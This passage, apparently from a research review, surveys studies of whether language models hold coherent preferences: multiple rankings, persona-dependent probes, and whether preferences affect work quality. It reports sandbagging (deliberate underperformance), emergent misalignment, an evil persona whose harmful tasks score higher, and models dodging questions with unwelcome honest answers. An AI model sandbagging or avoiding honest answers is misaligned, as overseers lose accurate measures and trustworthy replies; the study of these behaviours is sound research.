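| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.11 | 2.97* | 2.85 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 2.31 | 2.36 | 2.82 | 2.02 |

Multiple rankings are common for facts as well as for moral cases. Five of the seven models had about two or more for at least one factual task, and OLMo 3 and Qwen 2.5 had more for city populations than for the Moral Machine. Gemma 4 had one ranking for both factual tasks and for the Moral Machine but about three for jokes, while Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.6 had one for jokes and two or three for the Moral Machine. On average, moral choices came slightly ahead of facts, and jokes came behind both. Values range from 1 to nearly 5 in most columns, so a difference of half a ranking between means is only weak evidence of a real difference between tasks.

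The table also can't show how the number of rankings changes with scale, because the seven models come from five developers and differ in age and training as well as size. Some also reason before they answer. Gemma 4 is larger and newer than Gemma 3 and has fewer rankings for the Moral Machine but more for jokes.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) covered a much wider range, with 75 model configurations from 0.27 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. For each one, Takemoto estimated how strongly nine factors, such as people's ages or whether they were crossing legally, affected its choices, and calculated the distance from the average human pattern. A tenfold increase in parameters reduced that distance by about 21%. This fits Millidge's prediction that models' values should become more human-like with scale, at least for answers to dilemmas.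 Larger models also varied less in this distance. Takemoto points out that they could be converging on one moral profile or only answering more reliably. Takemoto did not measure how many rankings each model had.

### How far to trust the counts

A model can have an effective number of 1 and still be inconsistent. OLMo 3 had one ranking for half-lives but also the largest excess shortfall on that task, 7.7 percentage points, while GPT-OSS had two rankings and the smallest, 1.9 points. A single Bradley–Terry ranking always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so the fit to OLMo 3 must leave most of its inconsistency unexplained. Qwen 3.6 was consistent on city populations, where it came close to one ranking and had an excess of only 0.02 points.

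High counts also need care because the program could find at most five rankings, and OLMo 3's 4.86 and DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 are almost at that limit. When Chawla, Thompson and Young tested the program on artificial data, it recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. It also did poorly when most answers were random, or when there were many rankings that closely resembled one another.

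To check whether the extra rankings improved predictions, they repeatedly left out a fifth of the pairs. In most cases, the mixture predicted the missing results at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for city populations and jokes. There is therefore less support for the several rankings of cities attributed to four of the models than for the several rankings of isotopes.

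The data also don't show whether any two answers came from the same ranking, because each answer came from a separate query and the fitting program used only the number of times each item beat each other item. Asking a model for many comparisons in one conversation would be a more direct test, because a model that had settled on one ranking should then stick to it. The researchers acknowledge that noise correlated between items could look like several rankings, and that no independent evidence yet confirms the rankings they found. They suggest looking for signs of these rankings in models' written reasoning or activations. They say models behave "as if" they had several rankings, and make no claim about the mechanism.

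### Confusion about Denver, or plural values

Chawla, Thompson and Young attribute multiple rankings in the factual tasks to confusion about particular items. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States, but two of DeepSeek-R1's rankings, with weights of 29% and 12%, put it third, almost level with New York. The ranking with the most weight put it 41st out of 50. Qwen 2.5's rankings showed similar confusion about Louisville. In the value-laden tasks, by contrast, they interpret the multiple rankings as distinct systems of value, which a model could have learned from millions of authors and from many raters who disagreed with one another.

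The human data fit this second account well. The most common human ranking of whom to spare places children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The second most common ranking reverses this, favoring doctors and executives. Gemma 4 has only one ranking, which resembles the most common human one (a rank correlation of 0.68).

Among the language models, though, the evidence is much weaker. Gemma 3 comes closest to having two rankings, but neither matches a recognisable ethic. One spares pregnant women but sacrifices children in strollers, which looks more like the confusion about Denver than a moral outlook. The fitting procedure treats cities and pedestrians in exactly the same way, so it cannot distinguish confusion from a moral outlook. The researchers can call the Denver case a mistake because a census supplies the right answer.

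Looking at where a model's rankings disagree might be a better way to distinguish confusion from a second system of values. Confusion should affect a few unrelated items, while a second system should shift many items that share a trait, such as social status. Ideally, the second system should also predict the model's choices in new dilemmas that involve the same trait.

On either account, a model that switches between coherent rankings lacks determinacy. It can give different answers to the same question, and a user who asks once can't tell which ranking produced the reply. Developers can correct this for city populations with more data about Denver, but for moral cases they first have to decide which ranking they want.

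### Stable mistakes and stable opinions

A model's answers about facts can contradict each other for reasons other than multiple underlying rankings. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) lists several. A model may date the same event differently in two comparisons, answer "before" more often than "after", or reverse the order of two objects while reasoning and then fail to reverse the answer.

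Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (2025), found that GPT-4o made the same factual mistakes when they rephrased a question or asked it in another language. Such stable mistakes could reflect a consistent but wrong picture of the world. But GPT-4o often gave inconsistent answers to substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. Like the taxi networks whose directions fitted no possible street plan, it may not have used a single picture for every task.

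*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, including GPT-5, on multi-step tasks. Overall, models were more accurate when they behaved consistently on a task. On the hardest tasks, however, 52 of the 61 cases of consistent behaviour ended in an answer scored as wrong. Many errors were to be expected, because the paper defines a hard task as one that models usually got wrong. But three of the four models were less accurate on these tasks when they behaved consistently than when they didn't.

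*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) is the closest earlier study on values. It used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, written with the help of GPT-4, to check whether models gave similar answers when the wording, language or format changed, or when two questions concerned the same topic. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so. Models were less consistent on controversial topics. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model took a steady position on women's rights but not on euthanasia, and people showed a similar contrast.

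The comparison with people favors the models, because Moore and colleagues used the probabilities that a model gave to each answer, whereas a person could only pick one. A model that is split 50–50 on every question about euthanasia scores as perfectly consistent, while an equally undecided person who says yes once and no once scores as highly inconsistent. This may also help explain why most models were more consistent before assistant training than after, if the earlier versions spread their probabilities more evenly.

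Moore and colleagues did not test whether consistency rises with model size, because smaller models had trouble giving answers in the right format. They describe consistency as necessary for having a value, but caution that their results do not show that models hold any particular human values.

### An orderly ranking is not a desire

Qwen 3.6's answers about city populations were almost perfectly consistent, with almost no cycles. A utility function fitted to them would predict its choices well and give New York the highest utility. This doesn't show that Qwen 3.6 wants cities to be large, because the questions were about size and its answers were consistent because cities can be ranked by population.

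A model could produce an orderly ranking of outcomes in the same way, if it is asked which of two outcomes it prefers and reports the one most people would call better. The Moral Machine question makes this especially easy because it asks who should be sacrificed, which a model can answer from its knowledge of common opinion. Gemma 4's single ranking of pedestrians could therefore reflect either a firm moral preference or reliable knowledge of what most people say.

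If Qwen 3.6 did prefer that people live in large cities, it would presumably recommend Chicago over Denver to someone who asked where to move, even if that person hadn't mentioned city size. A ranking of outcomes needs similar support from a model's behavior before it counts as evidence of the model's preferences.

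## How preferences change with the character a model plays and the wording of the question

A language model can play many characters, so a ranking fitted to its choices may describe only the character it was playing. Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant by default, and most studies of preferences test that character.

### Strong and weak preferences

Nottingham's *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* quotes Daniel Paleka, a researcher at ETH Zürich, who distinguishes strong preferences from weak ones. A strong preference persists across reasonable changes in context, wording and framing, while a weak one is a tendency that appears on average over many trials but reverses under different conditions.

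A fitted utility function can't show whether a model's preferences depend on the character it plays or the wording of the question unless the experimenter varies both. Suppose a model chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time with one wording and 30% of the time with another. An experimenter who uses only the first wording will find a clear preference for tea. One who uses both equally often and pools the answers will find a slight preference for tea, at 55%, which doesn't match the model's behaviour with either wording.

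Nottingham spent a year trying to extract utility functions from language models and now doubts that these functions are a helpful description, because models' answers are partly random and depend heavily on the prompt. Random utility models allow for the randomness. Dependence on the prompt is a more serious objection, because a single ranking can't describe a preference that reverses when the question changes.

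### Rewording the question and changing the task

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell raised this concern about surveys of models' cultural values in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), arguing that such evaluations are unreliable. *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), a Federal Reserve working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, cites that study among several that question whether models have stable preferences, then uses games from economics to test whether they do.

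In the dictator game, a player divides a sum of money with someone who has no say in the matter. Most of the open-weight models that Cook and colleagues tested offered close to an even split. The researchers described these choices with a standard utility function for people who dislike inequality. For a player who keeps a share s of the money, where s is at least half, it is

U = s − β(2s − 1).

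The term 2s − 1 is the gap between the two players' shares, and β measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. An even split always has a utility of 0.5. If β is 0.6, keeping everything has a utility of 0.4, so the player shares. If β is 0.4, keeping everything has a utility of 0.6, so the player shares nothing. The models' estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than that usually found in experiments with people.

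When Cook and colleagues hid the social setting, for example by presenting the decision as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves. Switching from the first to the third person also changed their choices systematically. Prompts that gave the model a demographic or social identity had a more limited effect.

The shift towards self-interest may have causes other than unstable values. A fair-minded person might split a windfall with a stranger but see no reason to give money away at a currency exchange. In the formula, a modest change in β can turn an even split into no sharing at all. The models' written reasoning sometimes referred to the economics literature, so some even splits may come from recognising a famous experiment. The effect of switching to the third person is harder to explain in these ways, if the payoffs stay the same.

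Trhlik and colleagues, whose work on exchange rates showed that preferences shift between writing tasks, also compared those shifts with the effect of rewording the question. For example, they asked models that were writing a news article or a Reddit post which of two countries has better "vibes". For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons between tasks, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10% of tests and changing the sampling randomness in 5%. A preference can therefore pass the usual checks on wording and still be weak in Paleka's sense.

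When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. Rankings of world events, including nuclear war, were much more stable across contexts.

Changing the task affected the models' answers to both factual and subjective questions about countries, but it affected the subjective ones more. Two of the six questions had factual answers: which country is more democratic, and which has the higher life expectancy. Across the five models, changing the task made a statistically significant difference in 31% of comparisons on these questions and 40% on the subjective ones. Claude showed the opposite pattern, with significant changes in 14 of 20 factual comparisons and 19 of 40 subjective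 ones. The changes were smaller on the factual questions, where the average gap in rank between richer and poorer countries moved by 0.4 places, compared with 1.9 on the subjective ones.

*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* suggests that different prompts may draw out different modes of response, each internally coherent. Its experiment could not test that idea. Characters make it easier to test because a researcher can specify which one the model plays.

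### A direction in the activations that predicts choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences inside two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They gave each model two tasks at a time and let it choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They fitted a utility for each task from these choices, much as in *Utility Engineering*. They then trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks to predict a task's utility from the model's activations after reading that task alone.

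On new tasks, the probe's predicted utilities correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On tasks from topics left out of the training data entirely, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. The probe outperformed a baseline probe trained on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that summarises a text as a list of numbers, and its advantage was larger on the left-out topics. The encoder processes the whole request, which makes it a more demanding baseline than averaged word vectors.

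*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project, also tested probes on the version of Gemma from before Google trained it as an assistant. These probes predicted the finished assistant's preferences less well, but still better than chance. This fits Millidge's argument that much of what a model needs in order to represent values comes from ordinary text. The assistant's fitted utilities were also stable, with a correlation of 0.94 when the researchers repeated the measurements on the same trained network.

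The probe's scores also changed when a prompt changed the model's preferences. After the prompt "you adore cheese", for example, the probe scored tasks about cheese higher, and the changes in score had a correlation of about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. In a harder test, Gilg and colleagues wrote ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt and changed only the sentence about the character's interests. Of 50 tasks, the one matching that interest rose most in score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

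### The evil persona

The most revealing character was Damien Kross, who enjoys other people's suffering and finds constructive work disgusting. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and added a response that carried out each request. They compared the probe's scores at the end of those responses with and without the Kross prompt. The table shows the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones.

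| Scores from | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The researchers trained the probe only on the assistant's choices, yet under the evil persona it gave harmful tasks the higher scores. Gemma therefore seems to use partly similar representations for the tasks the assistant likes and the tasks the evil persona likes. If the probe detected only a fixed property such as harmfulness, its ranking of harmful and harmless tasks should not have reversed.

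The reversal was clear only in Gemma, and only at the end of a completed response. In Gemma at the end of the user's request, and in Qwen at both points, the difference between harmful and harmless tasks shrank but did not reverse. The encoder's scores moved in the same direction under the evil persona, and they did reverse for true and false statements when the prompt included an instruction to lie. Some of what a character would like can evidently be inferred from the text alone.

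To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations for the first of two tasks and subtracted it from those for the second. Varying the strength moved the probability that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to 99%. Adding a random direction of the same size had no effect. The intervention also worked under all six other characters they tested, moving the probability from about 5% to 95% on average. It could make the evil persona choose a harmless task, which suggests that the direction does more than strengthen obedience to the character's prompt.

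Two results limit what we can conclude from this. In a small pilot with Qwen, where the probe was more accurate, the same intervention at a similar strength shifted choices by at most about 6 percentage points, and versions up to 40 times stronger shifted them by no more than 17. Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, so Gemma can evidently make nearly all of its choices without the direction, even though the direction can be used to control them.

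### A shared mechanism, or an assistant playing a part

These results could mean that a network has a shared mechanism for evaluating options, which it uses for whichever character it is playing. On this view, training gives the network the ability to have preferences, the prompt supplies much of their content, and the network has no determinate values until someone specifies the character. A developer would then have to make sure both that the assistant character has good values and that the network keeps playing that character.

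Alternatively, the default assistant may have values of its own that role-play temporarily overrides. Those values could be definite even though the model's choices change with the persona. To learn them, researchers would need to study the assistant and discount what the model does in other roles, because those choices, like an actor's lines, would be poor evidence of its own values.

On one reading, the assistant's preferences persist beneath every role. If so, when a probe is trained on one character and tested on another, its predictions should lean somewhat towards the assistant's preferences. Gilg and colleagues found no lean specific to the assistant. After they accounted for the preferences of the training and test characters, the probe's predictions matched an imaginary mathematician's preferences slightly better than the assistant's, and matched two other characters' preferences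 about as well as the assistant's.

There is also some direct evidence of sharing between characters. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, but a probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. For all 42 ordered pairs of characters, a probe trained on one predicted the other's preferences better than their similarity alone would suggest. But a correlation of +0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. In the earlier report, with the same model and evil character, the probe's correlation was −0.16, so this result seems to depend on details of the method.

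Characters also share a representation of preferences only in part. When probes trained on one character were applied to another, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the first character's preferences and only 0.43 with the second's. When Gilg and colleagues made Qwen a sadist by fine-tuning rather than prompting, probes barely transferred in either direction. Probes did transfer for the characters that other researchers had trained into a small Llama model. Training a character into a network may therefore sometimes create preferences that the network represents separately.

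A model can also answer as its default assistant character when prompted to play another. When the researchers gave Gemma the evil persona's prompt and asked what makes a meaningful life, it refused to play the part and described itself as a harmless assistant. After they added the preference direction, it answered as the villain. The refusal is consistent with a default character that has its own priorities, but a trained habit of refusing would produce the same response.

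Overall, the evidence favours a partly shared mechanism for the characters Gemma is prompted to play, but it doesn't settle the question for other models or for characters instilled by training. Whether or not the mechanism is partly shared, the assistant's own values could still differ from one training run to the next.

### Whether facts change with the character

If training fixes knowledge more firmly than values, a model that plays a villain or a historical figure should change its preferences but keep its representation of the facts. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested the prediction about facts in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and used probes trained to separate true statements from false ones.

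The researchers compared two kinds of false statement on the same topics: those a character would have believed and those the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light but rejected other false claims about physics. They scaled the probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Fine-tuning Llama on 300 answers in a character's voice raised the scores of falsehoods the character would have believed by only 0.05. Prompting also left the truth representation largely intact, though under every method these falsehoods scored somewhat higher relative to the ones the character would have rejected.

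The models' behaviour showed a similar pattern. The researchers presented one of the character's false beliefs as something the model had said, then asked the model whether it was sure. The table shows how often Llama defended the claim after three kinds of training, and how much the probe's score changed.

| Training | Rise in score of false claims | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a historical character's voice | 0.05 | 14% |
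| Deeper training in the character's worldview | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious in unrelated situations. The rise in the last row is only for the claims that moved the most, those that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them. The defence rate in that row covers a wider set of claims. Training that changes a model's values can therefore also change what it represents as true, particularly when the facts are morally charged.

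In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found larger changes without any training. They gave Gemma 3 27B a transcript in which it had supposedly described the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%, and the probe still separated true answers from false ones. On questions about chakras, accuracy fell from 78% to zero, and the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. When Gemma played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the scores switched back and forth with each turn. The scores changed much less after Gemma had supposedly written a science-fiction story, so playing a role seems to matter more than reading about the topic.

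The two studies seem to disagree about facts that are central to a role. One possible reason is that Lampinen and colleagues measured activations as Gemma gave a yes-or-no answer, when a probe might detect what the character ought to say instead of what is true. They had seen this problem with an "opposite day" prompt, which reversed the directions for both factuality and ethics, and they retrained the factuality probe to withstand it. A result from Gilg and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Their preference probe also separated true statements from false ones in Gemma, and that separation reversed when the model played a compulsive liar. However, Sturgeon and colleagues, who mostly measured statements in the user's message, report similar results when the model itself made the statement, so where the activations were measured may not fully explain the disagreement.

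Two of these studies tested Gemma 3 27B, which allows the closest comparison between facts and preferences. Role-play left its answers to general factual questions almost unchanged, while the evil persona's preferences were negatively correlated with the assistant's. The underdetermination thesis predicts this pattern, but the studies used different prompts and measures, so this isn't a controlled test. Representations of facts closely tied to a role were much less stable. The conversations had little effect on them in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, more in the 12-billion-parameter version and the most in the 27-billion-parameter one.

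## Whether stated preferences affect what models do

A model can give consistent answers about which outcomes are better without being motivated by them. Being motivated by an outcome means acting differently when the action would bring it about, for example by working harder or choosing another task. People can also rank things without this motivation, as when a dog show judge ranks the dogs without wanting any of them. Forced choices between imagined outcomes measure only how a model ranks them. Two studies from 2026 tested for motivation by measuring models' preferences and then giving the models work that would supposedly benefit something they had ranked high or low.

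### Advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models from two companies for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. They were concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A model could sandbag for its own reasons only if its preferences affected its behaviour without anyone telling it to act on them.

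The researchers chose 72 entities that a person might donate to, but did not disclose what kind of entities they were. Each of five models compared all 2,556 pairs five times and separately ranked 36 of the entities from best to worst. For every model, the correlation between this ranking and the one derived from the comparisons was 0.91 or 0.92. In new conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to donate to. The models' advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98.

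That match is less surprising than it looks, because the preference question asked which entity "has the most positive impact on the world". Anyone who thinks one charity does more good than another would recommend it to a donor, so the two questions are nearly the same. The result shows that a model's judgements carry over from one conversation to the next and could influence where people give their money, but not that the model wants any of these entities to receive money.

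Models often declined to choose, so Slama and colleagues also counted how many attempts an answer took. All five models refused more often when a request involved entities they had ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Their stated reasons also changed. Three of the models, when refusing to choose between highly ranked entities, said that the donation was a personal decision 96% to 99% of the time. For the lowest-ranked quarter of entities, that share fell to between 51% and 61%, and the models appealed to neutrality much more often.

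The refusals provide better evidence than the advice does that preferences affect behaviour, because the user wanted an answer in every case. But low-ranked entities may also be more controversial, and a model that had learned to avoid controversy would produce the same pattern.

### Accuracy on questions and longer tasks

Slama and colleagues then tested whether models do better work for entities they prefer. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user claimed to be in a competition and promised to donate the $1,000 prize to a named entity if the model answered correctly.

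On the main set of 9,427 questions, two models were more accurate when the prompt named an entity they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. A third showed the opposite pattern, which was statistically significant only on a second, smaller set, and the other two showed no relationship. Even in the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose only slightly, from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers. The correlation can be as high as 0.64 when the effect is this small because it measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not the size of the increase.

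The longer tasks required models to use tools such as a web search or a programming environment. They came from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Each model worked on behalf of its five most preferred and five least preferred entities, and none showed a significant difference between the two groups. The researchers acknowledge that this part of the study could have detected only fairly large effects. On Cybench, each model made 400 attempts for each group. Even if all the attempts were independent, the difference between two success rates would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is too large to detect an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

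### Offering models what they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman used writing tasks, where the quality of the work can vary more. They started from the seven models' fitted rankings, which had predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models also almost always ranked saving more lives above saving fewer when the lives compared were from the same religion, species or country.

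Each model wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese to English. The prompt said that if the model's entry won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as a conservation project expected to save 60 giant pandas. The model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which piece was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

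Zhou and Ackerman ran three further comparisons in the same format. In the first, both versions offered funding for care at a children's hospital, but one also told the model to use as much care and effort as it could. In the second, one version called the model "world-class" at the task and the other called it "skilled". The third compared a harmful cause with no cause. One of the harmful causes was research into biological weapons that target particular ethnic groups. The table shows how often the first version in each row won, leaving out ties.

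| Comparison | All tasks (95% interval) | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Effort instruction against none | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
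| Harmful cause against none | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

Preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to the quality of the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the effort instruction improved it in 25. Bigger differences in utility didn't help either. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. The result was the same when the researchers let the models reason before writing essays.

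Preferred outcomes could still have a small effect, because the upper end of their interval is a win rate of 53.6% and the judges declared more than half of the 8,400 pairs ties. Any such effect would be much weaker than the effect of asking the model to try harder.

### Why the effort instruction matters

The same judges usually preferred the work that models wrote when told to try harder. For most combinations of model and task, the null result therefore cannot be explained by judges being unable to tell good work from adequate work, or by tasks leaving no room for improvement. The work written under this instruction also differed in measurable ways. For example, the incident reports were about 66 words longer and proposed more concrete follow-up actions.

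Models might also have been doing their best in every version that offered a reward. To check this, Zhou and Ackerman compared work done for preferred outcomes with work done in the children's hospital version without an effort instruction. The work for preferred outcomes won 48.6% of these comparisons, so it was at a level that the effort instruction could easily improve on.

Models may already be performing at their limit on standard tests. In a post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman reports that urging models to do their best didn't raise their scores on tests of science, mathematics or programming. The UK study's results on question answering and longer tasks are also less informative for this reason, because that study had no comparable test of whether extra effort would help. The two models that did slightly better for preferred entities on BoolQ also became more accurate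 when the prompt named any entity, which suggests they had some room to improve.

The effort instruction shows that a model can write better when told to, but not that it responds to the promised outcome. The harmful causes address that concern, because they lowered the quality of the work when they appeared in the same competition prompt. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models against, rather than taking them from each model's own ranking. The drop in quality could therefore be a trained reaction to harmful text, whether or not the model expected the cause to receive any money.

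### What the null result leaves open

The models may not have believed the offer. No real sponsor would fund medical care for 1,000 people because of one essay about bike lanes, and a reader of Ackerman's post objected that a model can probably tell that the scenario is fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful causes had an effect in the same prompts, and that belief appeared much more often than suspicion in the models' written reasoning. This is some evidence against the objection, but models may react to harmful causes whether or not they believe the offer, and the main experiments allowed no reasoning. The prompts also told models to focus solely on the essay's topic, which could have weakened the effect of the reward.

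A second possibility is that models have preferences that don't affect the quality of their work, just as a surgeon may like one patient more than another and operate equally well on both. Developers train assistants to be helpful whatever the cause, and Slama and colleagues suggest that this training may suppress the effects of preferences. If so, preferences could still affect behaviour in unclear situations or in models with weaker training. They also suggest that the preferences could be shallow associations learned from text, which they consider the likely source of their own results. Such associations might have little effect in any situation.

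Neither study settles which explanation is right. Ackerman concludes that we should assume by default that these models have no desires, and that preferences which look misaligned are likely not a safety concern. The first conclusion depends partly on whether other kinds of behaviour show motivation. The second goes too far even if the models have no desires, because the donation study shows that a model's ranking can shape its advice, and biased advice can do harm.

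### Choosing a task instead of doing it better

Preferences might affect which task a model chooses even if they don't affect how well it does the task. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between two tasks and then started on the one they chose. Models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than of creative tasks of similar length. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The fitted scores imply that a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the uncomfortable one about one time in seven.

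This last result is relevant to the conflict between being accurate and pleasing the rater. A model that avoids uncomfortable questions whenever it can may never have to give an accurate but unwelcome answer, so tests that examine only its answers would miss this preference.

The strongest preference was for questions that Wang and colleagues called "leisure". They let models write about anything, then had a language model compose questions that would lead to similar texts. Models nearly always chose these over questions that people posted on Quora. However, the leisure questions were the only artificial ones in the main comparison, and models also preferred well-written questions, so style may explain some of this preference.

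More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between the logarithm of the cycle rate and a combined benchmark score. The trend weakened and was no longer statistically significant (rank correlation −0.43) when the researchers left out six models that strongly favoured the option in one position. As in *Utility Engineering*, part of the apparent gain in coherence may come from more capable models being less swayed by the order of the options.

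Choosing a task is closer to acting on a preference than choosing between imagined outcomes is, because the model has to do the task it picks. But a model might choose a task because it predicts it will do well on it. Ackerman raises this possibility about *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026), in which five older models rated from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models tended to choose tasks they had rated higher. Their ratings also correlated with the judged quality of their work (0.33 to 0.41), but this correlation is across different tasks, and models may give high ratings to tasks they are good at.

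Nahum and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the task the same and changing the incentive. Promising a $1,000 reward made models more likely to choose a task but didn't consistently improve their work. Telling them the task was meaningless reliably made the work worse. Together with the effect of harmful causes, these results suggest that a discouraging prompt can lower quality more reliably than an attractive reward can raise it.

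Models' choices between actions don't always follow their stated preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard questions about preferences with their choices in strategic games. The answers implied more concern for the other player's payoff and for the environment than the choices did.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that a model's account of what it would do fitted other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own. Other models' answers about themselves even predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. A stated preference may likewise reflect what a model has learned about AI systems in general.

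### The standard set by world representations

The best evidence that a network uses its representation of the world comes from edits like those to Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, which changed its predicted moves to match. A comparable test of preferences would be to edit a model's internal ranking, for instance by moving tigers above pandas, and check whether it then wrote better essays when the prize would save tigers.

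Neither of the two main studies changed a preference inside a model and then measured how well the model did its work. Slama and colleagues measured correlations, and they state that their results don't establish causes. Zhou and Ackerman ran a controlled experiment, but they changed the reward in the prompt rather than the model's internal preference. Gilg and colleagues came closest when they steered Gemma along a preference direction, but they tested which task it chose, not how well it did the task.

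A failed edit would also be hard to interpret. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a 20-billion-parameter model navigate a small grid to collect a key and unlock a door. They could use the model's activations late in its reasoning to predict fairly well how firmly it had settled on a move. But when they edited the activations by adding a direction associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than when they added a random direction.

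Adding a sentence to the written reasoning worked far better. When that sentence named the model's second choice as the correct move, the model switched to it in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. Okcu and colleagues caution that the failed edits don't show that the model ignores the information in its activations, because other edits might work. They were also trying to change the move directly rather than the model's representation of the grid, so the result is not a failure to replicate the Othello experiment.

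The same study shows that knowledge can fail to guide behaviour too. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to walk into it.

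## Whether larger models make consistent or erratic errors

A model that fails a task might fail the same way on every attempt or only on one attempt in ten. Consistent failure suggests a wrong belief or an unintended goal, while occasional failure looks more like an accident. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of language models' error is of each kind, and whether the mixture changes as models get larger and tasks get longer.

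### The "hot mess" hypothesis

The study tests the "hot mess" hypothesis, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. One of the study's co-authors, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, proposed it in a blog post (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). He reasoned that people are the most intelligent animals, yet they change their goals and undermine their own plans. Many accounts of catastrophe from misaligned AI assume instead that a superintelligent system would pursue one goal far more consistently than any person or organisation does.

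The first evidence came from a small survey in which volunteers listed 60 machine learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fits a single, fixed set of goals. Within each category, the entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. But the volunteers, all scientists who knew Sohl-Dickstein, often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the word differently. Sohl-Dickstein also notes that a crow might seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand less of what the crow is doing.

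### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues replaced these opinions with a measurement. Their coding tasks show most simply how it works. Each task comes with unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. Suppose a model's code passes one test in a share p of attempts, and each attempt scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average squared distance from a perfect score is 1 − p, which splits into two parts:

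1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The total error has two parts. The squared bias measures how far the average result is from a perfect one, and the variance measures how much the attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error.

| Model | Pass rate | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
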